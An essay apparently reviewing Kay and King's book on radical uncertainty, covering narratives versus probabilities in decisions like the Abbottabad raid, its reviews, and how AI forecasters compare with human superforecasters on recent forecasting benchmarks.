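The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, asks us to imagine Obama's friends giving the same range of estimates, with a middle value of about 75%, for Duke University to win a basketball game. He thinks Obama would then have said "three to one", not "50-50". The comparison is a little unfair, since the friends have watched Duke play many times and nobody had a record of similar compounds. Tetlock has better evidence from forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. His best forecasters gave probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events, and together they could distinguish many more than seven degrees of uncertainty. But each question had a well-defined outcome and a deadline, and Tetlock left open how useful such fine distinctions are. He also accepts that probability has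 limits, and will say only that the chance of intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way lies between 0.0001 and 0.9999.

By Kay and King's definitions, whether bin Laden was in the compound was a puzzle. He was there or he wasn't, and the advisers could sensibly put odds on it. Whether to raid the compound was much closer to a mystery, because no one could say with much confidence how much harm a failed raid would do. As Kirkus Reviews pointed out, it might have meant war. If the advisers had known that finding him would do twice as much good as raiding the wrong house would do harm, the raid would have been worth it at any probability above one third. Obama should then have gone ahead at 50%, 69% or 80%, and most of the argument over percentages would not have mattered. Friedman and Zeckhauser leave aside cases where nobody can list the possible answers, though they acknowledge that these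 often arise in intelligence work.

Kay and King also insist that Obama's "50-50" did not mean a probability of 0.5, although Friedman and Zeckhauser had assumed it did. I think this is less clear than they suggest, because Obama then said he could not assume "any greater certainty than that", which sounds as if he was comparing amounts of certainty.

### Telling a good story from a false one

The invasion of Iraq is an awkward case for anyone who recommends narratives, because a narrative was part of the problem. Kay and King blame the invasion on officials who did not allow enough challenge to the prevailing story, and their remedy is to be more willing to give such a story up. *Well-argued but not particularly deep*, a reader's review on Bookrastinating, quotes their central recommendation to organise action around a reference narrative while staying open to the possibility that it is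 false.

Law & Liberty's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Lies We Tell Ourselves about the Difference* complains that Kay and King never make clear how to manage uncertainty successfully. They say that people need a secure reference narrative to enjoy uncertainty, but also that bureaucrats who protect their own narratives become unable to decide anything. Their examples don't show that narratives work better than models, because they chose cases in which they already knew that someone had relied on a bad model. They would also need to count the cases in which models succeeded and narratives failed.

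Tetlock's forecasting tournaments give another reason for caution, because he found that people's ability to tell a good explanatory story was only weakly related to how accurately they forecast. Storytellers can also protect themselves with words like "could" and "might", which people take to mean anything from about a 10% to an 85% chance. Detail also makes a story more convincing, even though each added detail can only make it less probable, as the Linda problem in psychology illustrates.

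It helps to ask what else we should expect to see if the story were true, and whether we should also expect to see it if a rival story were true. The CIA found the Abbottabad compound by following a man it suspected of being bin Laden's former courier, who had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". That fits the story that bin Laden was inside better than it fits a drug dealer or a rich recluse, although another senior terrorist might have employed the same courier. A follower of Ramsey would recognise this as Bayes's rule, which raises the probability of whichever story made the evidence more likely. Kay and King's method has an advantage earlier, when people are still coming up with stories, because Bayes's rule compares only the stories that somebody has thought of. A red team that suggests a new story is therefore useful even if the percentage it gives deserves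 little weight.

Sometimes the best way to find out what is going on is to collect statistics. When Aviva Investors asked Kay about the pandemic in 2020, he said the big failure so far was in gathering information and called random testing "terribly important" because no one knew how many people had the virus. He was right. A random sample is useful because statisticians can calculate the probable error in its results.

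### Scoring a narrative

datascienceconfidential tried to test Kay and King's advice with the toy example of the three outcomes, whose chances are now 1 in 30, 2 in 30 and 27 in 30 although the third has never happened before. The statistician adds a fourth outcome that never happens, to stand for whatever a forecaster keeps in reserve for the unknown. If *x* is the forecast and *p* the true probability of each outcome, the score is

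V = 1 − Σ(*x* − *p*)²

A perfect forecast scores 1. The "ordinary Bayesian" here uses past frequencies. A person with a reference narrative either puts all the weight on the outcome that happened most often, or puts half there and holds back the rest. The blog post gives the first three scores in the middle column, and the same formula gives the rest.

| Forecast | Score if the odds have changed | Score if the old odds still hold |
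|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) | −0.26 | 1.00 |
| Narrative only (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Narrative, half held back (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) | −0.25 | 0.61 |
| Bayesian, half held back (1/6, 1/3, 0, 1/2) | −0.15 | 0.61 |

The cautious narrative does slightly better than the ordinary Bayesian, but only because it holds half in reserve. A Bayesian who also holds half in reserve does better than both, so the narrative itself makes the forecast worse. datascienceconfidential takes the narrative's slight advantage as a sign that Kay and King's recipe can work. All four forecasts are poor, because they assign zero probability to the outcome that will happen nine times in ten.

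The reserve also lowers the Bayesian's score from 1 to 0.61 if the old odds still hold. The past data look the same whether or not they do, so the forecaster cannot use the data to decide whether to hold anything back. The forecaster needs some other reason to think the world is changing, which makes Kay and King's question useful to a Bayesian too. The statistician calls the example "rather contrived", and it does leave out most of what a reference narrative is for. The kettle company's reserve is a room full of thermostats, which would help it through many different disasters even if nobody had predicted them.

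### How reviewers received the book

Newspapers and professional magazines mostly liked the book, in large part because of the pandemic. Robert Bruce wrote in *Accounting and Business* in May 2020 that there had probably been no better time in 70 years to publish it. In April, the economist Vicky Pryce told the Society of Professional Economists that it was fascinating and had come out "with a weird sense of timing". Kumar, in *Coping with uncertainty*, also thought the timing could not have been better. In *The Irish Times*, Paschal Donohoe, then Ireland's finance minister, connected it with his decision to have the state pay a large share of many workers' wages, which he made while many of his questions about the virus were unanswered. Central Banking's *Book notes* called it "this wonderful book". The timing was partly luck, and experts had long expected a pandemic, so its arrival does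 not show that their probabilities were useless.

Many reviewers thought the book too long. In January 2020, before the pandemic, Publishers Weekly called it "witty yet overstuffed" and said that repetition and too many anecdotes, some of them fictional, weakened the argument. datascienceconfidential enjoyed the first half but found the second long-winded. Pundit warned that many readers would find much of the book opaque, and advised them to read the preface to the 2021 paperback and the first and last parts.

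The warmest theoretical support came from the Austrian school, a tradition in economics that stresses entrepreneurs' judgment and distrusts mathematical models of the market. Mises Wire welcomed the book even though Kay and King "are not Austrians". Ludwig von Mises, the site's namesake, had argued that giving Roosevelt a 9 in 10 chance of winning the 1944 election was only a metaphor, because that election did not belong to a class of similar cases. The reviewer did find the book repetitive, writing that "readers will rarely be uncertain what the authors are going to say". Pablo Paniagua, in a review for a research centre at King's College London, praised the book's "Hayekian message" and wanted social scientists to stop relying on predictive models of complex phenomena. That goes further than Kay and King, who think models can be useful simplifications.

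Academic journals also reviewed the book, including *Oeconomia*, a journal on the history of economic thought (Boissonnet 2021). In *Society*, Cassam (2021) refers readers to David Omand's *How Spies Think* for a more sympathetic account of Bayesian reasoning in intelligence work, and recommends comparing Kay and King's discussion of the Abbottabad raid with Obama's account in *A Promised Land*. Frommelt, in a student-edited journal at New York University, says Kay and King overlooked how narratives can distort people's sense of risk. One of Frommelt's examples is Donald Trump's campaign for a border wall, which made the danger at the border seem greater than it was.

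Even critical reviewers tended to accept the book's main distinction. Law & Liberty called it useful, and datascienceconfidential found the case for it convincing, despite technical objections to the book's treatment of probability. Reviewers disagreed mostly about what should replace bad calculation. Savage, who shares many of Kay and King's doubts about large models, worried that people who don't build models would take the book as permission "to just talk about problems". He compares models to the instruments in a glider. When he was learning to fly, he could not control the plane until his instructor made him look out of the windshield. If he had to choose, he would take the windshield over the instruments, but he would rather have both. He holds up the example of William Perry, a former US defence secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, who said there had never been enough time or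 data to build a mathematical model at the Pentagon, but that his training had made him think about problems differently.

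## What the book says about computers, and how it applies to today's AI

Artificial intelligence is a minor subject in *Radical Uncertainty*. Kay and King describe it as computers that can learn from experience, and as "the means by which many believe that eventually all mysteries will become soluble puzzles". Erik Larson quotes this line in a February 2025 essay for Mind Matters, *Why Humans Aren’t That Biased, and Machines Aren’t That Smart*, and agrees with Kay and King that the belief is mistaken. They also reject the idea that losing to computers at routine mathematical puzzles makes human intelligence defective, since "few real problems have the character of mathematical puzzles" (quoted by the investing website Equity Mates, 2021).

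In these passages, Kay and King defend human intelligence but leave open what computers might do later. A writer at Equity Mates went further, taking them to mean that human judgement will always have a role, however powerful AI becomes. The book's blurb on New York University's website includes the phrase "the power of human judgment over artificial intelligence". Neither claim follows from the passages, because a machine that is good at puzzles might also turn out to be good at other things.

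ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than two years after the book. In his 2025 lecture, King mentioned AI only in passing and did not discuss language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and power chatbots. Others have applied the book to these models. The book's reviewer in Pundit, who claims no expertise in AI, thinks radical uncertainty must limit what chatbots can achieve, and invites readers to imagine Obama asking one whether to attack bin Laden.

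### The Linda problem

Kay and King's confidence in human judgement rests partly on their reading of a famous experiment. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked people whether it was more likely that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Between 85% and 90% of undergraduates chose the second answer, which can't be right if "likely" means "probable":

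P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller) ≤ P(teller)

If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and a 90% chance of being a feminist if she is a teller, the chance that she is both is 4.5%.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people reason badly. They assumed what Kay and King call axiomatic rationality, the view that a rational person obeys formal rules of consistent choice, including the laws of probability. Kay and King instead defend evolutionary rationality, meaning habits of reasoning that serve people well in their environments, whether or not those habits follow the formal rules. They think the students took the question to be about a story and answered it sensibly. Larson adds that we normally expect people to tell us only what is relevant, so anyone told about Linda's politics will assume they matter.

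This explains well why people choose the second answer, but less well why, as Larson reports, most of them stuck to it after someone pointed out the error. A habit that works in conversation can also do harm elsewhere. Someone who pays more for insurance against floods caused by storms than for insurance against all floods has made the Linda mistake and will lose money.

Language models learn from what people have written, so they can pick up our conversational habits and probably some of our mistakes. They don't fit very well into the division that was natural when the book came out, in which computers reasoned from axioms and people understood stories.

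### The argument against predictive AI

Kay and King never set out a step-by-step argument about AI, but their readers seem to have something like this in mind:

1. Predictive AI learns from past data.
2. Under radical uncertainty, past data do not fix the odds.
3. So more data and more computing power will not give AI well-founded odds under radical uncertainty.

The first premise describes a credit-scoring system, which compares an applicant with past borrowers and estimates the chance of a default. Suppose a new law makes it much easier to get out of repaying a debt. The process is no longer stationary, so the scores will be wrong for the same sort of reason as Goldman's risk figures in 2007. Adding data on ten million more loans made before the law would not correct them, because nothing in the system represents the law.

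A language model also learns from the past, but a bank can give it the text of the new law and ask what borrowers are likely to do. It will offer an explanation, suggest some rival ones and find weaknesses in the bank's plan, all of which Kay and King expect people to do with a reference narrative. The forecasting website Metaculus similarly instructs its own AI forecasters to describe a scenario in which the event happens and another in which it doesn't before giving a probability.

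People also have only past experience to go on, so learning from the past can't be a fatal handicap by itself. The usual reply, which Larson makes in his essay, is that people can think of an explanation nobody has given them. He calls language models large "induction machines", which extend patterns in their data, and says that solving a mystery takes abductive reasoning, which nobody has "the faintest clue" how to build. He thinks this is why self-driving cars have been "stuck at a stop light since roughly 2016".

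Larson was wrong about the cars when he wrote that. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and by the end of 2024 it was also carrying passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Larson could fairly answer that Waymo maps each area in detail before it starts, so its cars drive in a much smaller world.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, make a more careful version of this argument. They say that machine learning largely overlooks the ability to cope with a future that is different in kind from the past. Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard mathematics describes a task as a set of states, a set of actions, and the chance that each action leads from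 one state to another. The system may not know those chances at the start, but the designer assumes that they exist and usually that they stay the same, so the task is a small world in Savage's sense. Lehman and colleagues thought it would be "exceedingly ambitious" to put a car that had learned to drive only in the United States on British roads with no further training, although American tourists make the same switch every day.

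Lehman and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with evolution, which has no theory of uncertainty but has produced invasive species that thrive in places where their ancestors never lived. The comparison makes evolution look a little better than it is, since we notice the species that spread and not the ones that died out soon after arriving. Lehman and colleagues are more hopeful than Larson. They think researchers could build some of evolution's methods into algorithms, which would make the blind spot a fault in current methods and not a permanent limit on machines.

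Larson's claim about new ideas has also held up poorly. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had doubted language models partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew this objection because the models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.) These problems are extremely hard, but they are still puzzles. A proof either follows from the axioms or it doesn't, and a computer can check every step, so an AI system can try many ideas and keep the one that works. Nobody could check a plan for governing a postwar country that way. The proofs therefore don't show how well AI can handle mysteries, but they do show that a machine that learned from old work can produce something new.

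### AI against human forecasters

According to the second premise, past data do not determine the odds under radical uncertainty. The best evidence on how often this matters in practice comes from contests in which people and AI systems assign probabilities to the kinds of world events Kay and King write about.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of

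(*o* − *p*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 0.7 to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.49. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% will score 0.25. The measure also rewards honesty. Someone who really believes in a 70% chance expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

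ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, scores forecasts on an index where always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported in October that superforecasters, Tetlock's term for the most accurate forecasters in his research, scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that then happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, which is a Brier score of about 0.097. Harford points out that all these scores are closer to guessing than to perfection, but no forecaster could close the whole gap, because even someone who knows everything about a fair coin before the toss will still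 get 50.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, acknowledges the main weakness of its comparison. The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the result depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, raises further objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier research found that teams do better. The AI systems may also be copying betting markets. On questions where GPT-4.5 could see the market price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. The company has an interest in the matter, but its objections are reasonable.

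Metaculus runs a contest that avoids some of these problems. Professional forecasters and AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, answer the same questions during the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combines the answers of ten professionals and compares them with the combined answers of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means that the two teams did equally well:

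| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to rule out luck (p = 0.935). People still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. That summer, an AI system won a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given this only a 15% chance, the blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

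For questions like these, the argument's conclusion is false. In roughly a year, AI systems went from clearly worse than the professionals to about level with them, as the models and the software around them improved. Kay and King could reply that if anyone can forecast these questions well, the odds had a basis and the uncertainty was never radical. But the Metaculus Cup included a question about whether the United States would attack Iran, which looks very much like King's example of Russia and Ukraine. If every successful forecast counts as proof that the uncertainty was resolvable, the second premise is true by definition, and we can't use it to predict where AI will fail.

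A good average score can hide bad forecasts about rare and important events. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September, so the 5% forecast received a very poor Brier score of about 0.9. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Kay and King would expect this in a field that keeps changing.

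It is also unclear how much further AI forecasters can improve. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance. A tie between AI and the best human forecasters is consistent with their prediction, but also with AI soon overtaking those forecasters.

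### From forecasts to decisions

Every contest question comes with its possible outcomes already defined. The instructions that Metaculus gives its bots contain the question, the exact criteria for settling it and a summary of the news. One typical question asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. A person had to turn a large-world problem into a small-world one by deciding that this was worth asking and what would count as an answer.

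Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, show why this matters with a story about a hiker who reaches a fork in the fog with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The tool compared the paths by length when the hiker needed to know which was safer. Its answer was correct, so a study of whether the hiker should trust it would miss the mistake. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out their goals and options before it recommends anything. A language model could at least ask the hiker about the storm, which a route-finder that only measures distance could not do.

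Obama's decision raises the same difficulty, because it depended partly on what would happen if the raid failed, which forecasters call a conditional question. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts expect gradual improvement. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If voters throw out a government because the economy is weak, a weak economy will tend to follow a change of government even if the new government does no harm.

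The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, which nobody can do with history. This is a clever way to measure whether AI understands cause and effect. But a game with fixed rules is a small world, and an AI system that does well there might still do badly outside it.

The contests also don't test whether an AI system can recognise a question that has no well-founded answer. A Metaculus bot has to give a probability even when it has no basis for one. The closest to a test is an experiment in Bogdan's *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), which put 45 questions to seven language models and varied how long they reasoned before answering. Some questions had definite answers. Others had no settled odds or no settled answer, such as which of two patients should get the only ventilator. Longer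 reasoning cut accuracy on the unsettled questions by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 25), with no such drop on the questions with definite answers. The effect was weaker in the two most advanced models and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

Kay and King would probably like this result, because it suggests that a quick rule of thumb can beat a long calculation when the evidence is unreliable. But here the rule of thumb helped a machine, so evolutionary rationality may not be unique to people. The accuracy figure also calls for some caution, because it depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a good answer to a dilemma about a ventilator. And Bogdan measured how long a model should think, not whether it says so when nobody can give the odds.

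Some researchers have used the book to think about the dangers of AI itself. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take "radical uncertainty" in the narrow sense, to mean that nobody can even conceive of all the relevant events. They propose that one group should write detailed stories about AI disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Their model is an extension of a standard one from insurance, in which total losses by time *t* are

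X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*)

where N(*t*) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a disaster happens once in 50 years on average and costs £10 billion, the expected loss is £200 million a year. An insurer who looks only at history will put the rate at zero for any disaster that hasn't happened yet. Writing the story at least gets the disaster onto the list.

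There is a precedent in the United States, where a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over central Atlanta. The insurers know which buildings they cover and the scenario specifies the wind, so they can estimate the damage fairly well. They have much less evidence about how likely such an attack is. For the same reason, underwriters' probabilities for many AI disasters are likely to be much less reliable than their estimates of the damage. An insurer could still use the damage estimates to decide how large a loss it needs to be able to survive.

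Kay and King would also want the people who make the decision to take part in this work. Harford says a good scenario exercise is valuable partly because it gets experts and decision-makers to think together. He compares asking an AI system for a forecast to having it write an essay, because the person who asked misses out on the thinking, however good the result is. He also mentions research by Tetlock and two colleagues, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. An official who only reads an AI system's forecast doesn't get that benefit, even if the forecast is as good as a superforecaster's.
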